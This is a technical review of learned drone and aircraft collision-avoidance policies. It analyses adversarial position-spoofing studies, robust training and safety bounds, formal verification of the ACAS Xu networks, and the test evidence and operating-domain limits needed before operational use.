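The linear formula's estimate of the lowest value is wrong by at most L/2 times the sum of the squared limits κᵢ², where L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. Halving every limit cuts this maximum error to a quarter. Zongo and colleagues describe the formula as accurate for sufficiently small changes, but they report neither L nor a comparison with a slower search for the true minimum. A change of 60 m is not small next to a 100 m threshold. The penalty jumps by a full point at that threshold, so the value may change abruptly just where the attack moves the aircraft.

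### Whether the lowest value causes the worst action

A false observation does harm only through the action the policy takes in response, and the result of that action depends on the real traffic. In the table's invented example, an intruder is dangerously close and the ownship should slow down.

| Observation | Estimated value | Policy's action | Value of that action in the real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
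| Accurate | −0.15 | Slow down | −0.15 |
| Intruder appears 60 m closer | −0.80 | Slow down | −0.15 |
| Intruder appears 60 m further away | −0.02 | Hold speed | −0.50 |

The formula would select the observation that makes the intruder look closer, because its estimate of −0.80 is the lowest. That observation would do no harm, since the drone slows down anyway. The observation that makes the traffic look safe is the harmful one, but it has the highest estimated value of the three. An attack designed to cause the worst action would use the true observation to score each action that a false observation might produce.

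False alarms can be dangerous when drones control only their speed. Suppose a drone brakes from 20 to 7.5 m/s for a nonexistent threat while another follows 600 m behind at 20 m/s. If the follower doesn't react, it comes within 100 m after 500 / 12.5 = 40 seconds. At a crossing, unnecessary braking can also put a drone in the path of traffic it would have passed safely. The attack in the March study may therefore cause much of its harm by creating conflicts rather than hiding them.

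### Training against the attack

Zongo and colleagues first trained a nominal policy with PPO on accurate observations. They then froze a copy of it and trained a robust policy on a mix of true and false observations, with R between 0 and 0.5. They computed the attack's gradients from the frozen copy, so the attack didn't change as the robust policy learned.

The robust policy's training score included two extra penalties. The invariance penalty grows when the policy chooses differently after a true observation and its false counterpart. The anchoring penalty grows when the policy departs from the nominal policy on accurate observations. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. For example, if a policy with two possible actions has a 50% chance of slowing down after the true observation and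 a 57% chance after the false one, the divergence is about 0.01.

The researchers ran 100 episodes at each corruption rate. With accurate observations, the two policies were about equally safe. The nominal policy had almost no NMACs up to a corruption rate of about 0.25, but the count rose steeply after that, to about 18 per episode at 0.95. The robust policy had almost none up to about 0.35 and about 5 per episode at 0.95.

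Robust training thus extended the range of corruption rates with almost no NMACs by only about ten percentage points. Its larger benefit was at high rates, where it prevented more than two-thirds of the nominal policy's NMACs. The tests used the same kind of attack as the robust training, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds. Zongo and colleagues also don't specify which network supplied the gradients during testing. If it was the frozen copy, the attack targeted the nominal policy's weaknesses, and an attack computed from the robust policy's own value estimates might have done more harm.

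An ablation test removed one of the two penalties at a time. Without anchoring, the policy had many NMACs even when every observation was accurate. The easiest way for a policy to treat true and false observations alike is to respond less to the traffic, and the invariance penalty alone does not discourage this. With anchoring alone, the policy performed well at low corruption rates, but its performance fell sharply above an R of about 0.5. The invariance penalty therefore seems to matter most at corruption rates higher than any used in training.

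### What the safety bound guarantees

Zongo and colleagues also derive a limit on how much performance false observations can cost. Let B be the average KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities after true and false observations, γ the discount factor, and Q_max the largest possible size of the total future reward. Then:

expected loss ≤ γR / (1 − γ) × Q_max × √(2B)

The derivation starts with Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, which caps the share of probability that moves from one action to another at √(B/2). Moving all of it could change the expected reward by at most 2Q_max, so one false observation lowers the expected reward by at most Q_max × √(2B). Multiplying by γR / (1 − γ) adds up these losses over all future steps, with later ones counting for less.

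The paper doesn't report B, so the size of the bound is unknown. A discount factor of 0.99 is common for PPO. With that value, an R of 0.35 and a B of 0.01, the first factor is 34.65 and √(2B) is 0.141, which gives a bound of 4.9 × Q_max. This adds no information, because two numbers between −Q_max and Q_max can't differ by more than 2 × Q_max. The rewards in this study are never positive, which lowers that maximum difference to Q_max, so the bound would be informative only if B were below about 0.0004. Zongo and colleagues use 0.01 as the weight of the invariance penalty, not as the divergence that remains after training.

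The limit is loose mostly because the calculation treats every changed action as a potential catastrophe. A speed change of 5 knots usually matters little, because the policy can reverse it a second later. If the choice of action at one step could never change the expected reward by more than 1% of Q_max, the same calculation would give a limit of about 2.5% of Q_max. That would be a useful guarantee, but someone would have to show that the 1% figure holds, including in the last seconds before an NMAC.

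The bound and its proof also concern different quantities. Zongo and colleagues state the bound for a "robust value" that scores a false observation as if the traffic were really there, but their proof concerns the loss from acting on a false observation in the real traffic. These differ for a policy that always holds its speed. It ignores its observations, so B is zero and the bound allows no loss. False positions can't affect how this policy flies, but its robust value is still lower than its normal value because the false traffic looks more dangerous. The bound therefore applies, at best, to the real loss. Even a loss of zero would not make this policy safe, since it never acts to avoid other aircraft.

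### Spoofing that lasts

In the March simulation, each observation is true or false independently of the one before. At an R of 0.35, a run of false observations lasts 1.5 seconds on average, and the chance that any given ten in a row are all false is about 1 in 36,000. The policy can therefore soon correct a mistake.

Real spoofing lasts as long as the transmitter runs and the aircraft is in range, and its effects can last longer. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover after interference. A drone at cruising speed covers one of the simulated 10 km routes in just over eight minutes, so it could fly a whole delivery with a false position. A 35% corruption rate in the simulation does not correspond to a city where 35% of drones are under continuous attack.

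The results at high corruption rates are more relevant to such an attack. At an R of 0.95, a run of false observations lasts 20 seconds on average, long enough for two drones closing at 20 m/s to go from 500 m apart to 100 m. At this rate, the robust policy still had about five NMACs per episode. In their July paper, Zongo and Wei acknowledge that real operations may involve levels or patterns of degradation that were not in training.

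The simulated attack is also more flexible than spoofing in one respect. It computes false positions separately for each ownship, so two drones can receive different positions for the same intruder at the same moment, whereas a spoofed drone would broadcast one false position to everyone. The attack is more limited in other respects. Its 60 m limit comes from measurements of signal reflections in cities, and a spoofer could shift a position much further. The simulated drones also always stay on their routes, while a spoofed drone might leave its route because its autopilot would steer by the false position.

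### Correcting inputs or overriding actions

In the July study, Zongo and Wei kept the routes, the drone type and the 100 m threshold, and used a policy trained only with accurate observations. They changed the meaning of R. Every observation is now a blend of the truth and a false picture:

observation = (1 − R) × true state + R × false state

At an R of 0.35, positions are off by up to 21 m on each axis at every step. The attack now hides danger by making aircraft appear further apart and approaching traffic appear to move away. Headings stay accurate, on the assumption that the drone measures them with a magnetometer and inertial sensors. Because the errors are always in the same direction, this study more closely resembles a persistent attack.

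Zongo and Wei compared two safeguards. Both start by assuming a maximum corruption level, R_max, and calculating the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions. With an R_max of 0.7, this calculation moves each of the two aircraft 42 m towards the other on each axis and adjusts each speed by 1.4 m/s so that the gap closes faster.

The first safeguard overrides actions. The policy still acts on the uncorrected observation, but a hand-written rule checks its choice against the worst-case situation. The rule uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive when the situation is safe enough:

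h = distance² − 100² − α × distance × closing speed

The constant α, measured in seconds, sets how heavily h weights the closing speed. An action passes if it would keep h at 80% or more of its current value after one second. Suppose an intruder on the same route is 250 m ahead in the worst-case picture, the gap is closing at 20 m/s, and α is 5 seconds. Then h is 62,500 − 10,000 − 25,000 = 27,500, and an action must leave it at 22,000 or more. Holding speed would lower it to 19,900, while slowing by 5 knots would leave it at about 23,800. So if the policy chose to hold speed, the rule would make the drone slow down instead.

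The second safeguard corrects inputs. It gives the worst-case positions and speeds to the policy and uses whatever action the policy then chooses.

Overriding actions made no measurable difference to the number of NMACs at any value of R_max, but correcting inputs made a large difference. The table gives NMACs per episode for an R_max of 0.7 and an α of 5 seconds.

| R | No safeguard | Corrected inputs |
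|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Reported mean | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The reported means don't match the six rows, probably because they cover all 21 levels of R that Zongo and Wei tested. The average minimum separation rose from 250 m to 375 m. With R_max at 0.1, the correction was too small to help much once R reached 0.25, and with R_max at 1.0, it caused false alarms when positions were nearly accurate.

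### Why correcting the inputs worked better

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each method looks. The hand-written rule uses the distance and closing speed over one second. The policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, and an override can interrupt a sequence that would have worked. Correcting the inputs leaves those sequences intact. They also note that the rule was added after training and has only three coarse actions available, so their result doesn't rule out better override methods.

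Their tests of α support this explanation. Raising α from 1 to 20 seconds made overriding progressively worse, until it was worse than having no safeguard, but hardly affected input correction. The main comparison set α to 5 seconds, so it probably understated how well overriding can work.

The match between the attack and the correction may explain the result just as well. If the attack uses its full range at an R of 0.7, it moves the aircraft 42 m apart in the observation, and the correction moves each of them 42 m back. The policy then receives nearly accurate data and performs as it was trained to. With the override, the same policy still acts on the false data, and a simple rule has to catch its mistakes. If an attack made traffic look closer, as the March attack often would, the correction would add to the error instead of cancelling it. Zongo and Wei tested only the attack that makes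 traffic look farther away.

They think the override's one advantage is its formal guarantee that an aircraft stays safe if it starts in a safe situation and every action passes the rule. A regulator might value that more than good simulation results. In the experiments, the override almost always found an action that passed, yet NMACs were as frequent as without it. This was true even with an R_max of 1.0, when the assumed error was at least as large as the real one, so some other condition of the guarantee must have failed. One candidate is the one-second prediction, which treats the intruder's speed as fixed although the intruder is also changing speed.

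When positions were accurate, the policy had more NMACs with input correction than without it, about eight in 100 episodes compared with about two. If the two versions were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so a real increase is plausible but not certain. With about 65 drones per episode, the rates are roughly one NMAC per 800 flights with the correction and one per 3,000 without it.

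If the increase is real, leaving the correction on permanently could cause more NMACs than it prevents. If positions are either accurate or degraded at an R of 0.25, the correction adds 0.06 NMACs to an accurate episode and removes 0.17 from a degraded one, so it reduces the total only if more than about 26% of episodes are degraded. Reflections may degrade that many episodes among tall buildings but not over a suburb. Zongo and Wei suggest an R_max of 0.7 to 1.0 for dense city streets and 0.4 to 0.5 for suburbs. Switching the correction on only during an attack would avoid the added NMACs, but it requires a way to detect spoofing.

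Zongo and Wei blame excessive caution for the extra NMACs. Their formula may also contribute, because it moves aircraft by a fixed distance even when they are closer than that on one axis. With an R_max of 0.7, the two moves add up to 84 m per axis. If an intruder is 80 m ahead and 70 m to the right, the corrected observation places it 4 m behind and 14 m to the left, although the most dangerous position would be zero on both axes. A policy given a position behind the aircraft instead of ahead might speed up when it should slow down. Stopping the correction at zero would remove this error.

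The extra caution may also lengthen flights, but Zongo and Wei did not measure flight times. They warn that an attacker who could falsify headings might defeat the correction by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing. They also leave open whether input correction would help the robust policy from March. Neither study tests MVP or another complete hand-written resolver with the same false positions.

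### Why the failure counts differ

Without protection, the policy had about 18 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode in the March study at an R of 0.95, but 0.67 in the July study at an R of 1.0. Both studies used the same routes, speed range, NMAC threshold and position limits.

| | March study | July study |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of R | Chance that an observation is false | Size of the error in every observation |
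| Position error at R = 0.35 | Up to 60 m per axis, 35% of the time | Up to 21 m per axis, all the time |
| Aim of the attack | Lowest estimated value | Hidden danger |
| Heading | Off by up to 5° | Accurate |
| NMACs per episode near the maximum R | About 18 | 0.67 |

The different meanings of R can't explain the gap, because at the highest values of R, almost every observation in both studies contains an error of up to 60 m per axis. At low values of R, the results may not conflict. The July policy had 0.19 NMACs per episode at an R of 0.25, which would look like zero on a chart that extends to 18.

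If hiding danger is the surest way to cause a bad action, the attack's aim should have had the opposite effect. One reason it did not may be that the policy normally keeps drones far apart. Under the July attack, the minimum separation still averaged 250 m, so an error that hides part of the gap often leaves enough room.

The March attack also follows the network's gradients, so it can exploit sensitivities unrelated to real danger, including sensitivity to heading, which the July attack does not alter. It may also cause widespread unnecessary braking. Erratic switching between true and false data is a less likely cause, because switching is most frequent at an R of 0.5, while the March study reported its highest count at 0.95.

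Differences in the simulations could also matter. In March, Zongo and colleagues didn't give the number of drones per episode or say whether two drones that stay within 100 m of each other for several seconds count as one NMAC or several. The policies may also come from separate training runs.

Running both attacks on the same frozen policy, in the same traffic and with the same counting rule, would show how much of the 27-fold gap comes from the attacks. Until that test is run, the July figure of 0.67 is a poor estimate of the most harm that false positions of this size can cause, since another attack within the same position limits may have caused many times more NMACs.

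## The ACAS Xu networks examined by formal verification

Given enough time, a complete formal verification method either proves that a rule holds for every input in a chosen range or finds an input that breaks it. One of the most popular test cases for such methods is a set of neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

### A table compressed into 45 networks

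ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5° per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3° per second). The advisory depends on the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

The original design reads the advisory from a table. Its designers model how aircraft move and set penalties for NMACs and for unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculates a score for every advisory a in every situation s on a grid:

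Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average, over the possible next situations, of the best score available there)

R is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. The system gives the advisory with the highest score.

The score table in an early ACAS Xu prototype takes up more than 2 GB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent flight management computer from GE Aerospace has only 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table's scores, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine times to loss of vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons and takes the other five inputs. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 45 networks together need about 3 MB.

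The ACAS Xu networks learned by imitating a table rather than by trial and error, so tests of them show how well a neural network can approximate a known rule, not how safe reinforcement learning is. They still have the same problem as the learned policies in earlier sections, because nobody specified what the networks should do between their training points.

### Checking a single decision

Most verification of neural networks checks one decision at a time, which researchers call the open-loop problem. A typical rule for ACAS Xu requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

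The two-input drone policy used earlier to illustrate adversarial attacks shows how such a check works. The drone turns if 3x₁ − 4x₂ is above zero, where x₁ is the intruder's closeness and x₂ is the predicted miss distance in kilometres. If the intruder is 400 to 500 m away and is predicted to pass at 100 to 200 m, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2. The lowest possible score is then 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so one calculation proves that the drone turns everywhere in this region. If the region included misses of up to 400 m, the lowest score would be 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, and the drone would not turn in one corner of the region.

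A real network is harder to check. Each neuron in the ACAS Xu networks outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If the sum has the same sign throughout a region of inputs, the neuron is linear there. If the sign can change, the verification program has to consider both cases, and 300 such neurons would have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Programs can rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, especially in small regions, but a check can still take days.

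In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) searched one of the 45 networks for adversarial inputs. They sorted about 2.66 million inputs with known correct advisories into groups of similar inputs that shared the same advisory, and checked each of the 40 densest groups for up to 12 hours. The network gave the right advisory throughout the region checked in 18 groups, and they found adversarial inputs in six. They could rule out only some wrong advisories in nine groups and reached no conclusion in three. The paper gives no result for the remaining four.

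The network's developers asked for a stricter test that varied only the intruder's distance and bearing. The intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds had to match those of nearby inputs that the network handled correctly. Four of the six groups still contained adversarial inputs. For some of these, the network advised a strong turn in the opposite direction to the correct one. Domain experts agreed that the errors were valid but described them as short-range or borderline cases that were not crucial.

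The 18 proofs also cover only part of each group. The groups are ball-shaped, but the program could check only a diamond-shaped region inside each ball. With five inputs and the same radius, the diamond has about 5% of the ball's volume.

One wrong advisory does not necessarily cause a collision, and a series of advisories that each look reasonable can steer the aircraft into danger.

### Working backwards from a collision

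Checking a whole encounter means following a loop in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, and the new geometry becomes the next input. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains that this *closed-loop* verification is often harder than checking single decisions because it has to combine the network with the physics of flight.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent every NMAC, defined here as an approach within 500 feet horizontally once vertical separation is lost. They assumed conditions that favour the system, with perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and at once, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies straight. A failure under these conditions therefore cannot be attributed to bad data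 or a slow pilot.

They worked backwards from the NMAC:

1. Divide all possible NMACs into small boxes, each covering a narrow range of positions, speeds and headings.
2. For each box, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the turn the ownship was making.
3. Round those earlier situations to a grid and run the network on each grid point. Keep only those in which the network really would have commanded that turn.
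4. Repeat from the situations that remain.

If no situations remain, the system cannot reach that box. If the chain extends beyond 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, it describes a complete encounter that ends in an NMAC.

The first grid used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5°, which gave 1,267,200 boxes. Rounding makes the number of inputs finite, so the computer can run the network on each one instead of analysing its neurons. Because rounding also changes the system slightly, Bak and Tran replayed each unsafe encounter with the original network and exact inputs. If the aircraft then passed safely, they used a finer grid and searched again. The search usually found the first real NMAC in less than a minute.

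### A turn into the intruder's path

In one of these encounters, a drone flies at 114 feet per second (68 knots). An intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind the drone and to its left at 1,100 feet per second (652 knots). The table shows the encounter through to its end.

| Time (seconds) | Distance (feet) | Advisory | Total turn to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | Clear of conflict | 0° |
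| 7 | 54,540 | Weak right | 0° |
| 27 | 34,828 | Weak right | 30° |
| 54 | 7,604 | Strong right | 70.5° |
| 61 | 254 | Strong right | 88.5° |

If the drone had not turned, the intruder would have crossed behind it and missed by about 4,260 feet, more than eight times the NMAC threshold, according to the closest-point formula applied to the starting positions. The turn moved the drone about 3,700 feet to the right, onto the intruder's track.

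An intruder at 652 knots is faster than a normal airliner, but the networks' training range included speeds up to 711 knots (1,200 feet per second). In another encounter, at more ordinary speeds, the drone flies at 66 knots (111 feet per second) and the intruder at 231 knots (390 feet per second). Shortly before the end of this 159-second encounter, the network switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the intruder crosses the line directly behind the drone.

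Bak and Tran suspect that the way the network receives the bearing caused this switch. Directly behind the drone, the bearing jumps from −180° to 180°, so the input goes from one end of its range to the other even though the intruder has hardly moved. Christensen and colleagues suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly at that point, but they left this for future work.

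Bak and Tran did not run the original table through the same encounters, so their results don't show whether compression introduced the errors. The network may have copied some of them from the table. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) cites earlier work that found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe.

### What random simulation missed

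Researchers originally tested the compressed system in 1.5 million simulated encounters based on real flight patterns, with sensor noise. The probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was about 1 in 10,000, but such a result doesn't show whether the noise or the network caused the NMACs.

Bak and Tran simulated encounters under their assumptions, drawing the starting geometry and speeds uniformly from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 150 million encounters produced about 1,700 NMACs, or roughly one in 88,000. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, so that an NMAC also required the timing to match, the rate was about one in 21 million.

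Random simulation found failures, but it gave a misleading picture of where they occur. In every NMAC at the same altitude in these 150 million runs, the intruder was flying at 928 feet per second (550 knots) or more. The encounter with the 231-knot intruder shows that the networks can also fail around slower traffic, which includes most airliners. Someone who relied on the simulations alone could have concluded that the networks were safe at those speeds.

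The missed encounters lay within the range of speeds, distances and angles the network was trained for, and they involved none of the distribution shifts covered in earlier sections. If one encounter in 100 million triggers a particular fault, a test of 150 million random encounters has about a 22% chance of missing it.

### Proofs for simpler systems

Other researchers have proved that neural collision avoidance can be safe, under narrower conditions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents two open-source systems inspired by ACAS X. VerticalCAS tells the ownship to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS tells it to turn. Both use networks trained to copy a table, and the networks gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time in VerticalCAS and 97.9% in HorizontalCAS. These rates don't show whether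 the remaining advisories are dangerous.

Their proof works forwards in time. It divides the possible situations into cells and finds every advisory the network could give within each cell. It then assumes any of those advisories could apply anywhere in the cell, and marks all the cells the aircraft could reach a second later. The process repeats until it adds no new cells. If none of the marked cells contains an NMAC, the system is safe under the stated assumptions. The proof can fail even when the system is safe, because the method includes some movements that could never happen.

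The VerticalCAS proof assumes that the intruder flies level. The HorizontalCAS proof fixes the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. The table shows how far Julian and Kochenderfer could relax the other assumptions.

| System | Condition | Did the proof succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Vertical acceleration within 5 ft/s² of the expected value | Yes |
| VerticalCAS | Vertical acceleration within 6 ft/s² | No |
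| VerticalCAS | Pilot responds up to 3 seconds late | Only with a block on repeated reversals |
| HorizontalCAS | Exact turns and an intruder that flies straight | Yes |
| HorizontalCAS | Both aircraft's turn rates vary by up to 0.2° per second | Only after retraining to alert more readily |
| HorizontalCAS | Position error of up to 5% of the distance | No |
| HorizontalCAS | Both aircraft fly at the same speed | No |

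Reversals in the advisories explain two of the failures. If a pilot responds late to "descend", the ownship may still be climbing and pass above the intruder, and the network then advises a climb. The pilot has started descending by then, and the cycle can repeat. Position errors had a similar effect in HorizontalCAS, because many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn.

Bak and Tran's results are consistent with this work. With the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, their method also proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe with rounded inputs, in about a minute. The same networks failed when the speeds could vary over the full range. A proof at one pair of speeds is therefore weak evidence of safety at other speeds.

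They also proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is at least 592 knots and far faster than a delivery drone. This proof applies to rounded inputs and checks the distance only once per second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger circle between checks. This gap weakens the proof but not the counterexamples, in which the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other at a check.

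Clavière and colleagues' analysis of the ACAS Xu networks covered the time between decisions. They fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second and assumed that the ownship first detects a straight-flying intruder at 8,000 feet. After 12 days of computation, they proved safety for 90.3% of the starting situations. The other 9.7% were undecided, mostly with the intruder approaching from the front left or front right. Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever it enters an undecided situation.

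Teuber and colleagues used a method whose safety guarantee has no time limit. It starts from a mathematical proof of which climbs and descents are safe, then checks that the network always chooses one of them. They applied it to larger VerticalCAS networks for encounters with an intruder in level flight, and left out "clear of conflict" advisories.

The network was safe after only two of the eight previous advisories examined, "do not climb" and "do not descend". In one unsafe case, the network switched its advisory to the ownship from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute to descending, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) followed six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, the researchers found counterexamples even for the two safe cases.

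Julian and Kochenderfer's proof started from the moment the system begins to issue alerts. Teuber and colleagues instead checked every situation from which a safe escape still exists, including some that the network's earlier advisories might have prevented. This stricter test matters in practice because an intruder may appear late or a pilot may have ignored the earlier advisories.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

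Single-decision checks have become much faster. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 checks based on ten rules, and allows 116 seconds for each check.

Other recent work gets more information from single decisions. *Prophecy* (2025) infers rules that link the values of a network's internal neurons to a particular advisory. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network violates a safety property. These bounds are more informative than a simple "fail" verdict when only a small part of the input range is unsafe. Neither method follows the aircraft through an encounter.

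In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a different approach for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They compared each network with the original table at every grid point and stored the table's advisory wherever the two disagreed. In flight, the system checks this smaller correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The networks matched the original table at 99.65% of grid points for HorizontalCAS and 97.77% for VerticalCAS. The complete systems, including the correction tables, take up 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB respectively.

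This guarantees that the system matches the table at every grid point, but real aircraft are usually between grid points. There, the system rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original design blends the scores of neighbouring points. HorizontalCAS has 41 bearings. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 10,000 feet, a 4.5° error moves the intruder's apparent position almost 800 feet sideways, more than the NMAC threshold. Any dangerous advisory in the table also remains in the corrected system.

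Both aircraft again have fixed speeds, of 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, compared with 53,792 in their version.

None of these 2025 and 2026 results proves safety over a whole encounter with sensor error, a freely manoeuvring intruder or several aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer's method can include sensor error, but their proof failed at 5% error. The intruder turns they could allow were very gentle, since an aircraft turning at 0.2° per second changes course by only 12° in a minute.

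Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) proved in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that, under certain conditions, the ownship always has a physically possible manoeuvre that avoids an intruder free to make its own decisions. The proof does not show that a particular network chooses such a manoeuvre every time.

Verification is even harder with several aircraft. The HorizontalCAS proof needed 74.1 million cells for one intruder. With two intruders, the same grid would need about 5.5 × 10¹⁵ cells to cover every combination of their positions and headings. The drone policy in the Delft density experiments has 31 inputs, and rounding each to only ten values would give 10³¹ combinations. Verifying such a policy over a whole encounter would require a method that does not have to list every combination.

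## What the evidence requires before operational use

Nobody has yet proved that a learned resolver is safe over a whole encounter with real sensors and several aircraft, so a decision to use one would depend mostly on tests. An air traffic service or drone operator would need to know how often the resolver fails, under what conditions that failure rate applies, and what takes over outside those conditions.

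### What a clean test record proves

Failures that kill people have to be so rare that most tests will contain none. If a resolver fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

If a resolver completes N episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/N for large N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.003 per episode. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/N. The transformer that Aziz and Wei tested had no NMACs (approaches within 500 feet) in roughly 220 crowded episodes, so NMACs could still occur in up to 1.4% of such episodes.

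Aviation targets are far stricter. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, uses a target for en-route separation of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours, in each dimension (lateral, longitudinal and vertical). Suppose each of the 1,000 clean episodes contains 20 aircraft that fly for half an hour, or 10 flight hours. The upper limit on the NMAC rate is then 3 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, which is 60,000 times the target. Most NMACs don't end in a collision, and onboard equipment would prevent some of the collisions that would otherwise occur. But even if only one NMAC in 100 led to an accident, the upper limit on the accident rate would be 600 times the target.

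Showing directly that a resolver meets the target would take 3 / (5 × 10⁻⁹) = 600 million flight hours without an accident. The London simulator built by Pepper and colleagues runs at up to 200 times real time, so with 20 aircraft in the sector it could simulate 4,000 flight hours per hour. A hundred copies running in parallel could simulate all 600 million hours in about two months.

The harder problem is that the limit on the failure rate applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose 1% of real episodes involve a closed landing site, which the tests never included, and the resolver fails in one in 20 of those. Its real failure rate is then at least 0.0005 per episode. A million clean test episodes would suggest a rate below 0.000003, and running more would not reveal the error.

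Researchers can use fewer simulation runs by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic and giving each one less weight in the average. The resulting estimate depends on how often they assume each kind of encounter occurs, and nobody knows those frequencies well for drone deliveries over a city.

The trials also have to be independent. Sixty encounters in one episode share the same layout and wind, so they provide less evidence than 60 separate episodes. Choosing a policy by its test results can also make it look safer than it is. If ten policies each have a true failure rate of 0.003, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through 1,000 episodes without a failure. Researchers who pick that policy need to test it on new episodes before applying the 3/N rule.

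### Writing down the conditions of use

An operational design domain is a written statement of the conditions in which a system may operate. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, wants evidence that an AI-based system works safely and reliably within its declared domain (EASA, 2026). The table gives an invented example for a drone resolver. For each condition, it lists a possible check and a weakness of that check.

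| Condition | Limit | Possible check during flight | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | At most 150 drones per square nautical mile | Count the aircraft that broadcast a position | Aircraft without transmitters |
| Position accuracy | 95% of reports within 10 m | Compare satellite positions with radar | Drones that fly below radar coverage |
| Wind | At most 10 m/s | Compare airspeed with ground speed | Gusts further along the route |
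| Route layout | Crossings at 30° or more | Read the flight plans | Drones that leave their planned route |
| Other aircraft | At least 95% run the same policy | Read the operators' declarations | Installed software that has stopped working |

These limits describe the airspace, but a network receives only a list of numbers, so engineers have to translate the conditions for the whole system into ranges and combinations of network inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on this step. The translation can lose information. The Delft drone policy, for example, receives data on at most three intruders at any density, so an observation with three intruders could come from moderate or extremely dense traffic.

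Testing each condition separately isn't enough either. Pham and colleagues found that manoeuvre errors lowered their resolver's success rate much more with 15 aircraft than with two. Dividing each of the five conditions in the table into four bands gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than 0.003 per episode in every combination would take about a million episodes without a failure.

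A narrower domain needs fewer tests, but real traffic would leave it more often. Each departure requires something else to keep the aircraft apart.

### Detecting unfamiliar traffic

A runtime monitor is separate software that checks during flight whether conditions are still within the operational design domain. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) presents a framework for developing, simulating and monitoring these domains.

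Besides checking limits like those in the table, a monitor could measure how far the current observation is from the nearest ones in the training data. It could also predict each aircraft's position ten seconds ahead and compare that with the position later reported. A run of large errors could mean strong wind, faulty data or an unexpected manoeuvre.

A monitor could also use the dropout method that Guo and colleagues tested in unfamiliar sectors, and raise an alarm when the five runs of the policy produce conflicting actions. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because all five runs come from the same training and can share a mistake.

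Sensitive monitors produce many false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks once per second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. An hour has 3,600 checks, so each aircraft has a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. If conditions leave the domain once per 1,000 flight hours, there are about 360 false alarms for each time this happens, and people would soon learn to ignore them. Averaging the measurements over a longer period reduces false alarms but delays real alarms.

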